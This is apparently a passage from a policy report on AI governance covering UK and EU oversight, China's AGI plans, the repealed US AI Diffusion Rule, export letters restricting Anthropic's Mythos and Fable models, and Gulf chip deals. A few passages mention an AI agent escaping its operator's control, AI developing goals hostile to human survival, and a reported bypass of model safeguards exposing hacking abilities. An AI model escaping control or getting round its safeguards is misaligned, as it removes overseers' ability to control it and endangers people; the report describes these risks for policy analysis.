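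In a speech on the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan compared the institute's experts to Britain's first factory inspectors. Parliament had passed laws to protect children working in mills, but they achieved little until it created an inspectorate of just four people in 1833. The AI Security Institute has no law comparable to the act of Parliament that the factory inspectors could rely on. Narayan told AI companies not to release systems they cannot control, but he announced no penalty for those that do.

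### Money and law behind the plans

The EU's strongest legal power comes from its AI Act, which predates the 2025 plans. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations generally have to test them for severe risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, so it would cover many efficient models that the American bill would not. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can also evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

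| Step | Money | Law |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI factories | Part of €10 billion for 2021–2027 | EuroHPC regulation |
| EU gigafactories | €1 billion committed by the EU, with up to €4 billion more possible | Regulation 2026/150 |
| Apply AI Strategy | About €1 billion from existing programmes | A strategy, so not binding in itself |
| EU testing of frontier models | AI Office budget | AI Act |
| AGI Preparedness Report | None | None |
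| UK public supercomputers | Up to £2 billion | A spending plan |
| UK testing of frontier models | Existing institute | Voluntary access |
| UK response to agent incidents | No sum announced | None so far |
| UK reporting of near misses | No sum announced | Possible changes to a bill |

The Commission can demand access to a model for testing, but Negele and colleagues say its AI Office has a narrow mandate and a fairly small budget. The British institute has more experience of examining dangerous capabilities but has to ask companies for access. Sharing methods and results would help both, though companies might object if confidential information from voluntary tests reached a regulator that could fine them.

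Neither the EU nor the UK has a finished plan for an emergency caused by an AI system. The EU's AI factories can give priority to computing for crisis management, which would help officials model a flood or a pandemic but wouldn't stop an AI agent attacking hospitals. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, and the Commission could order a dangerous model off the market, but national governments control most of the police, intelligence and emergency services that would have to respond. Britain has fewer governments to coordinate and has begun to plan. Its AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, reports directly to the Prime Minister, so it could settle disputes between departments before an incident.

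## China's plans for advanced AI

China's leaders issued three main policy texts on AI in 2025, none of which mentions AGI. The texts are mostly about using AI across the economy and making the necessary chips and software in China. The five-year plan that followed in March 2026 devotes half a sentence to a term that can mean AGI. Analysts disagree about whether Beijing is racing the United States to build AGI, partly because they translate that term differently.

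### The Politburo session of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's roughly two dozen most senior officials, held its first study session on AI since 2018. An expert lectures at these sessions, and Xi Jinping then gives a speech that signals his priorities to the rest of the government. According to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a summary by the state news agency Xinhua, Xi wanted China to be self-reliant in AI and "strongly oriented toward applications". He asked for breakthroughs in basic theory and told officials to concentrate on mastering high-end chips and foundational software.

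Xi also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, pointed out in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* that Chinese leaders had not previously called AI risks unprecedented. Xi did not name any particular risk, so an emergency response could mean stopping an AI agent that has escaped its operator's control or taking down a deepfake that has started a panic. Wagner and Zhou note that existing Chinese rules deal mainly with political content, privacy and bias, although standards bodies and security experts increasingly discuss threats to human existence.

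The State Council's AI policy of August 2025 and the five-year plan both use much the same wording, so it is more than a passing remark. Neither specifies who would raise the alarm or who could order a company to shut down a model. China's published plans for an AI emergency are therefore about as incomplete as Britain's.

### AI Plus

The State Council, China's cabinet, released its main AI policy, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, on 26 August 2025. The policy has three target dates and covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, public wellbeing, governance and global cooperation.

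| By | Target |
|---|---|
| 2027 | AI broadly integrated into the six fields; smart devices and AI agents reach a penetration rate above 70% |
| 2030 | The rate passes 90%, and the "intelligent economy" becomes a major source of growth |
| 2035 | China has fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society" |

The percentages are less informative than they look, because the State Council did not specify what they are percentages of. Its examples of smart devices include AI phones and computers, connected cars, home appliances and wearables. China could get much of the way to 90 per cent as people replace their old phones, even if few companies change how they work.

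Even so, the targets affect what officials do. The National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, coordinates the initiative, and local governments write their own versions. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) repeats the 90 per cent target for 2030 and adds a local target of core AI industries worth more than 250 billion yuan. A follow-up policy for factories, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

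AI Plus also supports research that could lead to more capable systems. The State Council wanted new model architectures, more efficient training, better AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. It asked researchers to explore several technical paths at once, but gave no figures for any of these goals.

### The governance plan and the new international organisation

On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, China released its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan is non-binding, and most of its 13 points concern access to AI, especially for developing countries, through shared infrastructure, open-source software and training. China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governance and called on countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers",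 which presumably include American export controls.

The tenth point, on safety, recommends risk assessments, a system for testing AI, more research on interpretability, and sharing information about threats and emergency responses. These steps would help manage AGI, but the text does not discuss systems beyond human control or set any limit on development.

Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation on the same day, as CNBC's *China releases AI action plan days after the U.S* (2025) reported. The organisation began a year later as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai and 29 founding signatories. None of them is a major Western democracy, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Xinhua's commentary on Xi's speech at the 2026 conference, *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), describes the organisation's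 purpose as helping countries of the Global South develop and govern AI. An organisation with that membership could spread Chinese models and standards, but it could not negotiate limits on AGI with the United States.

Chinese officials may also be reconsidering how openly to share the country's AI models. Asia Society noted public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones, even as Xi was promoting open source.

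### General AI in the five-year plan

The National People's Congress approved China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 on 12 March 2026. The plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous one, according to the economist Martin Chorzempa in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). In the chapter 12 passage that caught foreign attention, the government plans to encourage work on AI agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI" (translation from Euclera's *15th Five-Year Plan*). Another passage, on brain science, proposes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system".

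Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. That is correct only if *tongyong* in the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) is read as "general" rather than "general-purpose", since it can mean either. A general-purpose AI system has many uses, as an ordinary chatbot does, but need not match a human expert at any of them.

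In the same DigiChina forum, the writer Johanna Costigan prefers the translation "general-purpose" and notes that the government's 2026 work report omits the term. She infers that officials see it as a worthwhile goal for researchers but not an urgent one. The researcher Zilan Qian disagrees about the translation in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. Qian writes that "general-purpose" was a safe reading of the term in the State Council's 2017 AI plan, but that the 2026 plan treats this kind of AI separately from "general-purpose large models", which it mentions in the next sentence.

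Qian's reading fits the passage better, because a government doesn't need to explore pathways towards general-purpose models that its companies already sell. But the plan also uses *tongyong* for those models, so the word alone doesn't show which translation is right. Either way, the plan gives this goal no deadline, budget or responsible agency.

### Institutes that name AGI as their goal

The aims of some state-backed laboratories are much less ambiguous. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) opened in 2020 with support from the city government and two national ministries. It aims to build agents with core human cognitive abilities, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. Its founder, Zhu Songchun, had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. A World Robot Conference brochure, *迈向通用人工智能*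 ("Towards AGI", 2026), lists later developments: special AGI classes at Peking and Tsinghua universities in 2021, a state key laboratory with Peking University in 2023, and in 2024 a virtual little girl named Tong Tong, presented as the world's first general intelligent agent.

Other public laboratories have their own theories of how to reach AGI. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence expects the main route to be "world models", which predict how the physical world will respond to an action. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Lab, considers learning through a robot body the last stage on the way to AGI. Qian finds this interest in robot bodies across much of Chinese AI research. A robot acts, observes the result and uses it to improve the robot's model. American developers more often hope that AI will improve itself by writing code and running experiments on computers, which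 would be a much faster cycle if it works.

### The case that Beijing is racing

The Jamestown Foundation makes the fullest argument that AGI is a top priority for the Party. It traces the goal from the 2017 plan through BIGAI and a series of local programmes to AI Plus. It argues that officials need not choose between AGI and adoption because the two support each other, with widespread use bringing in money and political support and frontier research giving China control of the technology.

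In 2023, Beijing's city government adopted measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI" through robots and brain-inspired systems, backed by shared computing power and research funding. The national plan used very similar language three years later, which suggests that the central government was adopting a local goal.

Other parts of Jamestown's argument depend on the disputed translation of *tongyong*. Jamestown counts competitions in Inner Mongolia and Anhui as AGI initiatives, but they rewarded companies for applying *tongyong* AI, which in that setting could easily mean existing models. It also calls the AI Plus targets "AGI-linked", but those targets are for the spread of devices and agents, and a country could meet them with 2025 technology.

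Chorzempa compares China's five-year plan with the American plan. Both present AI as a strategic competition and aim to speed up its development. The Chinese plan refers to winning "the strategic initiative", which shows that Beijing is competing hard in AI, though its stated goal is broader than AGI.

### The case for diffusion first

Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in the DigiChina forum on the Politburo session that China expects to win through adoption. Her best evidence is that after ChatGPT appeared, the government worked on making computing power and data available nationwide rather than putting key resources behind a few chosen AGI developers. With chips scarce, a government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably concentrate them.

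The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) says that most influential policy advisers in China doubted AGI was imminent. They thought current methods were promising but probably not enough to reach it. The leadership's more pressing problem was finding new sources of growth as the old model of cheap exports weakened. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has also promised that China "will not blindly follow trends". In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a written debate on the subject, the sceptic quotes this remark and the believer dismisses it as diplomacy meant to calm the Americans.

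The two sides interpret the choice of lecturer at the Politburo session in opposite ways. The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a professor who specialises in computer vision. Helen Toner of Georgetown University took the choice of an "old-school" researcher as a sign that the leaders had no special interest in AGI. Qian thinks AGI ideas have reached the leaders most directly through Zheng, because he has defined AGI as machines that perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world. Xinhua's summary does not include what Zheng told the Politburo.

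Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". The official texts fit that description better than they fit a race to AGI, because they set numerical targets for adoption but express only a general aspiration for AGI. These texts are evidence of the government's priorities, however, and Chinese companies may develop AGI anyway. MiniMax, a developer that its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a system that discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The institute also fed records of its agents' work back into training, which it called a "self-evolving closed loop". But neither organisation mentioned "recursive self-improvement", the usual American term for AI that improves itself without human help, and the institute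 justified its research partly by citing AI Plus.

### Why China wants its own chips

In April 2025, Xi called for self-reliance in AI so that no foreign government could take away China's hardware and software. Yang Jianlei writes more frankly about the weakness behind this goal in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), an article in the Party theory journal Hongqi Wengao. Yang writes that China still depends on others for high-end training chips, that its own software is immature, and that foreign companies dominate the main tools for building models. Yang hopes that foreign pressure will push Chinese engineers to find an alternative to the Western method of using ever more chips and electricity.

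The five-year plan promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits and other key technologies. Because money and government orders can speed up chip engineering only to a limited extent, the plan also aims to get more out of the chips China already has. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina that a national computing network will send work to data centres with spare capacity, and that central planners will have more say over where local governments build new ones. She cites a cloud utilisation rate of about 28 per cent in China and roughly 60 per cent in the United States. China's rate is lower because many state bodies still run their own small facilities.

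Chinese officials use government purchasing and subsidies to create customers for domestic chips. Charles Sun of Yale describes a proposed 20 per cent price advantage for Chinese products in government tenders and energy subsidies that reportedly halve power costs for some data centres using Chinese processors. Zhipu, the AI developer also known as Z.ai, adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before the plan was final because public contracts increasingly require it.

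Chinese leaders have pressed AI developers to use domestic hardware, according to USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), which suggests that they value a secure supply above speed. A government that wanted AGI as soon as possible would let its developers train on the best chips they could get, but this policy would be sensible for a government that expected a long race. The commission adds that Beijing has put no similar pressure on training methods, although several Chinese developers face accusations of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Their independence from American technology is therefore incomplete even when the chips are Chinese.

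The chip shortage may also influence what Chinese scientists believe about AGI. Qian suggests that people with many factories and too few chips are attracted to the theory that AGI will come from robots learning in factories. That doesn't make the theory wrong, and American developers with plenty of chips have a similar reason to favour their own.

### A change of tone in late 2026

Chinese officials paid more attention to the dangers of AI during 2026, but at first they focused mostly on political stability. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay warning that AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, according to The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party* (2026). Around the same time, China rejected American warnings about human extinction as "fearmongering", The Straits Times'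 *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reported.

Two months later, on 16 November, the Party's leading theory journal, *Qiushi*, published such a warning. It described an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reported that the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The warning differs sharply from Yang's article in June, which had presented AI as a production tool with no will of its own. But it may represent only the journal's view, and *Qiushi* did not call for slower development.

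Chinese developers were becoming more open about self-improving AI. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called the general concept "a very plain idea". On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump announced that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. China's short record of the meeting contains few details.

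## The AI Diffusion Rule: limits on chip exports by country

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule to control where in the world companies could build the largest AI data centres. The rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, limited how many most countries could buy, and controlled the weights of AI models for the first time. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply. The Trump administration announced its repeal two days before that deadline, so exporters never had to obey the limits.

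### Three groups of countries

BIS sorted countries mainly by the risk that someone would steal, divert or misuse chips sent there.

| Group | Members | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No licence needed if the buyer signed a certificate |
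| Middle group | Everyone else, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Switzerland | BIS would normally approve licences up to a national cap, then refuse them |
| Embargoed countries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, 18 others and Macau | Presumption of denial, as before |

The limits depended on the nationality of a data centre's owner as well as the data centre's location. A Chinese-owned data centre in Paris faced the same presumption of denial as one in Shanghai, and an Indian-owned one in Paris could not use the allies' exemption.

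The certificate was partly meant to address remote access. Buyers in allied countries had to promise not to rent chips to companies from outside the group for training the most advanced models, unless BIS agreed. They could still rent chips to those companies for smaller training runs or for running a finished model.

### What the national cap could buy

The cap for each middle-group country was 790,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP) for 2025, 2026 and 2027 together. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the cap works out as follows:

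790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100s

The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* rounds this figure to 50,000 high-end chips. BIS could double the cap for a country whose government committed to protecting the chips. The table converts the rule's main limits into H100s.

| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
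| National cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| National cap with government assurances | 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| Approved national operator, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Approved national operator, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The basic cap would fill half of one of the large gigafactories the European Commission wants, once expanded to full size. It is also almost exactly the size of the imaginary Calder AI's cluster, which took 59 days to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold BIS used for the most advanced systems. A country that put its whole allocation into one data centre could therefore have trained a model at that threshold, but it would have needed about 18 months to match the computing that Epoch AI estimates went into GPT-6 Astra.

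Few countries could have used the cap that way, because universities, banks, telecoms companies and government departments would all have wanted a share. BIS also gave every country the same amount, so India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same cap as Malta, with about half a million. The cap would have allowed fewer chips each year as chips improved. If each chip was 2.5 times as fast as an H100, a country would have reached the cap after buying about 20,000.

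The cap applied to the stock of chips in a country rather than to sales, so buyers could replace chips that had failed or that they had resold. Lost chips also stopped counting towards the cap, even though the rule was meant to prevent smuggling.

Small orders did not need a licence. Each buyer could import about 1,700 H100s a year from all its suppliers combined, after certifying that it was within the limit. A cluster of that size would need nearly five years to perform 10^26 operations. BIS counted purchases by the ultimate parent company, so a buyer could not multiply its allowance by creating subsidiaries. Only licensed chips counted towards the national cap, so 30 unrelated buyers could together have imported slightly more in one year than the cap allowed their country over three years. But the exception did not cover sales through distributors, which would have inconvenienced small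 buyers.

### Approved data centre operators

Companies that wanted to build on a larger scale in the middle group could apply for "validated end user" status, which BIS offered in two versions.

Universal status was open to companies with headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 allies. One approval would let such a company build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries, as long as it kept at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in the United States and the allied group and no more than 7 per cent in any one country elsewhere. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. So an American cloud company with two million H100s could have put up to 140,000 of them in Malaysia, nearly three times Malaysia's own cap. It could have put up to 500,000 across the whole middle group and would have had to keep at least a million in the United States.

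National status was open to companies from any country not under embargo, but an operator needed separate approval for each country. The limit for each operator in each country rose every quarter, from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. BIS set these limits to keep approved operators about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. Several operators could each use their full limit in the same country, and their chips did not count towards the national cap.

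The cap was therefore mainly a limit on buyers that could not or would not meet the security conditions. Those conditions were demanding:

- An accredited outside assessor had to confirm every year that the data centre met the federal standards for highly sensitive cloud systems.
- Server rooms could have no windows. The operator needed guards on patrol around the clock, or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes.
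- The operator had to track chips in transit, report any theft or loss within 30 days, and dispose of old chips in a way that outsiders could verify.
- People who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country could not have unescorted access.
- Controlled model weights had to stay on devices that no other organisation used, and the operator had to limit how fast data could leave through each connection.

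The limit on outgoing data relies on a model's weights being far larger than its answers. If a connection was fast enough to copy the weights within six months, the operator had to limit access to a narrow interface that it had checked for ways to extract them. For a model with one terabyte of weights, that speed is about 63 kilobytes a second.

### The first control on model weights

BIS also required a licence to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with at least 10^26 operations. It would normally refuse applications to send them to companies from outside the allied group. Companies from inside the group could store these weights without a licence in any country not under embargo, if the site met the main security conditions.

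The control also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to US rules. A French company that trained such a model in Paris on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to give the weights to an Indian customer. But the Indian customer could still have used the model over the internet, because BIS placed no new restrictions on such access.

Open-weight models were exempt. BIS knew of none above the threshold and judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open one, since there was little reason to steal them. This was sensible, but it meant the control on a closed model would lapse once open models caught up with it. In the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests in 2026, open models took four to seven months to catch up with closed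 ones.

The threshold would also have become less useful over time. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned early that year that such rules relied on developers continuing to improve models mainly through larger initial training runs, just as "reasoning" models were offering another route. BIS did count later stages of training, such as fine-tuning, but not the extra computing a model uses to work longer on an answer. Efficiency turned out to be a bigger problem, as it was for the same threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. BIS had conceded that compute was only a proxy for capability and that better measures might become available.

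Limits on chips are less vulnerable to Caputo's objection, since reasoning models need chips too.

### The reasons for the rule

The Biden administration wanted developers to train the most powerful models in the United States and allied countries. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), universal status would let trusted companies expand rapidly around the world "while keeping frontier training at home". BIS accepted that American developers might also need large data centres abroad, so it set percentage limits on them instead of banning them.

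BIS also wanted to stop diversion. Public reports had identified Chinese companies that used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in countries where no licence was required. A worldwide licence requirement would let officials see where large orders were going before the chips left. BIS considered theft of model weights even more dangerous, because a thief can immediately copy them anywhere and nobody can get them back.

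The third aim was to spread American security standards. A data centre company in Saudi Arabia or Brazil might not pay for guards and outside assessors for their own sake, but it would have a strong reason to if doing so let it buy six times as many chips as its whole country otherwise could.

These aims don't all support the same limits. A cap on chip imports by Poland, a NATO member, does more to keep frontier training elsewhere than to prevent smuggling to China. BIS said the allied list was based on governments' measures against diversion and on whether their economies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared interests. It did not explain in the rule how individual countries had fallen short.

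### Objections and replies

Ned Finkle, who runs Nvidia's government affairs, complained that officials had drafted more than 200 pages in secret and that the rule would restrict technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. He is right that companies had no formal chance to comment before BIS issued the rule, though BIS then invited comments until the compliance date. His point about gaming computers is weaker, because BIS had extended an existing exception to let exporters send chips not designed or marketed for data centres anywhere outside the embargoed group without a licence.

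Oracle's executive vice president Ken Glueck argued that the rule would shrink the market for American cloud and chip companies and hand it to Chinese competitors. In early 2025 China had too few advanced chips for its own developers, so it could not have replaced Nvidia abroad immediately. The danger from Chinese competition would have grown over several years, especially if middle-group governments came to see American supply as unreliable. Oracle's worry about its cloud business was more immediate, because the limits on universal operators would have restricted how American companies divided their investment between countries.

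The rule also split the European Union, placing ten member states in the allied group and leaving out 17, including Austria and Luxembourg, which were both planning AI factories. Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič responded that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that all its members should be able to buy chips without limits. Poland also protested. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recalls strong criticism from several allies placed in the middle group.

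BIS had given these countries some ways to get chips beyond the cap. A French or American company with universal status could have built data centres in Warsaw, and the Polish government could have offered assurances to double its allocation. The cap also left plenty of room for publicly funded machines, since JUPITER, Germany's largest, would have used less than half of it. But neither way of exceeding the cap resolved the Commission's complaint that the rule would divide a single market in which companies normally move equipment between countries without permission.

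Companies also complained about the burden. BIS estimated that the rule would add 800 submissions and that a typical form takes about half an hour, which comes to roughly 400 hours. That estimate left out the much larger cost of the security measures and the time buyers would spend waiting for decisions.

### The repeal

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. It said the requirements would have burdened companies and held back American innovation, and that putting dozens of countries in a second tier would have damaged diplomatic relations. Companies and allied governments had been making these objections since January. The reasons BIS gave did not address the Biden administration's concern about Chinese subsidiaries buying chips in third countries.

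BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, effective immediately, and planned to publish a formal notice of the repeal and later a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

BIS issued guidance on advanced chips at the same time, as Nikakhtar, Scheetz and colleagues reported in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). It had three parts:

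1. BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate US export controls even outside China, because Huawei had probably obtained them with American technology that it had no licence to use.
2. It told cloud companies and chip suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew that a Chinese customer would use the chips to train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.
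3. It described warning signs of diversion, such as a new customer with no history in the business, and recommended checks on buyers.

The guidance put more responsibility on sellers but set no limit on quantities. Countries such as Poland and Switzerland could again buy chips without a licence. Saudi Arabia and other countries that had needed a licence since 2023 still needed one. With no published caps, they had to negotiate bilateral agreements instead, beginning in the Gulf that same week.

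The formal repeal appears to have been slow. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes American trade regulations, still had the instructions on national allocations in a copy last checked on 26 August 2026. Companies could ignore the instructions because BIS had said it would not enforce them, but the government could in theory reverse that statement faster than it could write a new rule. Woodward and Rogoyski found no successor to the framework as of summer 2026.

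### The letters on Mythos and Fable

The repeal ended the control on model weights but left the laws behind it in force. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used those laws to send Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it needs a licence for exports that would not normally require one. Such letters take effect without a public rule or comment period. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States.

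The reported cause was a way to bypass the safeguards, which gave users access to the models' full hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, and some companies had to stop mid-task.

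A second letter, on 26 June, let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos, the more specialised of the two models. Apart from them, only approved American institutions could use it. On 1 July, 19 days after the first letter, Anthropic restored international access to Fable with tighter safeguards.

The letters went much further than the 2025 rule. For models, Biden's rule controlled only the transfer of weights, so people abroad could use any American model over the internet. It also exempted the foreign employees of American and allied companies from the start, while the Trump administration took two weeks to fix the problem of foreign employees' access for one model. Legal commentators thought the letters were the first use of export controls against access to a running model. Using American software remotely had not generally counted as an export.

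On the other hand, the letters avoided the weakness of a compute threshold, because officials named two models they considered dangerous and did not have to count training operations. Officials could also act within days of learning about a problem, whereas the Diffusion Rule took about a year to prepare. The withdrawal gave Anthropic time to strengthen Fable's safeguards, although a request to take the model down for repairs might have done the same without a rule about nationality.

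Acting that quickly made the department unpredictable. It published no criteria, so other developers could not know what would bring them a similar letter, and at first it made no exception for allies. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. Europe built its Galileo system at great expense because the United States could cut off its access to GPS, though it had never done so. They also cite reports that other leading developers have since let the American government approve the customers for their most advanced systems, which gives the government similar control without a letter.

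Neither method works on a model whose weights anyone can download. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which British and American government testers compared with the best closed models, run without their usual safeguards. Kimi K3 broke through an entire simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. On a harder test of 41 recent flaws in browser software, it never ran code of its choosing, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. In mid-2026 a licence requirement for American models could therefore still keep the most serious hacking abilities from foreign users, but not the ability to break into a poorly defended network.

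## Chip agreements with the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Two days after BIS announced the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule, President Trump attended the unveiling of a planned five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The administration replaced the country caps with agreements that offered chips in return for investment and security promises, and it reached such agreements with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar. By December 2026 it had approved far more computing power than the three countries had installed.

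### The deals of May 2025

G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, will build the campus on a 10-square-mile site and run it with American companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The department said American cloud companies could use the campus to serve the nearly half of humanity that lives within 3,200 kilometres. The campus's planned capacity of five gigawatts is roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the first gigawatt is for Stargate UAE, a computing cluster that will use Nvidia's GB300 chips.

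The official announcement did not give the number of chips. A Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025) described a draft agreement that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027, and possibly until 2030. G42 would get 100,000 a year, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would get the other 400,000 for their own data centres in the UAE. According to *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025), G42's share over the life of the deal would be equivalent to 1 million to 1.5 million H100s. That was about four times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed G42.

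Earlier in the same tour, Trump announced $600 billion of Saudi commitments, including large chip purchases from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. The main Saudi buyer is Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund.

### What each side promises

The three agreements follow a similar pattern:

1. The Gulf government promises to invest in the United States. The UAE pledged $1.4 trillion in March 2025, two months before Trump's visit, and the draft agreement also required G42 to build a similar data centre in the United States for every one it built at home.
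2. The Commerce Department agrees to approve chip exports, usually up to a stated total. Some go to a national company and some to data centres that American companies run.
3. The operators restrict who can enter the buildings and who can use the chips remotely, to prevent theft of the chips and of any model weights stored there.
4. They also carry out know-your-customer checks on anyone who wants to rent computing power. The two governments reserved the Abu Dhabi campus for large American cloud companies and other approved providers.
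5. The national company keeps its distance from China. G42 had already agreed under President Biden to divest from Huawei, which cleared the way for a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft.

A Saudi-American partnership signed in November 2025 tied easier export conditions to new Saudi investment, according to Carrington's *US approves Blackwells for G42, HUMAIN; US-Saudi summit news*. BIS issued licences for the UAE only after the Emirati government had committed to a "reciprocal investment amount", TechInformed reported.

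The largest investment figures are difficult to check. Qatar's economic partnership with the United States is supposedly worth at least $1.2 trillion, more than twice the size of Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, which Middle East Eye puts at $524 billion. Much of the total must therefore depend on future income, borrowing or ordinary trade. A promise to build one American data centre for each Emirati one is much easier to check.

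### From approval to delivery

When Trump left Abu Dhabi, the two governments had not agreed which chips counted as advanced or what security the UAE had to provide, and a working group was to settle both questions. BIS approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia exports to the UAE that October. On 19 November it authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, provided they met security and reporting requirements, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

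A GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, so each company could buy the equivalent of about 88,000 H100s. This was a lot of computing power, but much less than they wanted. G42's approval covered about a third of one year's allocation under the draft. The Peninsula reported that Humain announced a plan on the same day to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, and its approval covered about 6 per cent of that number.

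The first shipment took about six more months. In May 2026 the Emirati ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that it had arrived but gave no quantity, according to SceneNow's *UAE Receives First Batch of US AI Chips as $1.4T Partnership Expands* (2026). In early December G42's data centre company, Khazna, finished the two buildings that will hold the campus's first 200 megawatts. The buildings were only entering commissioning, when engineers test power, cooling and equipment before normal operation, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

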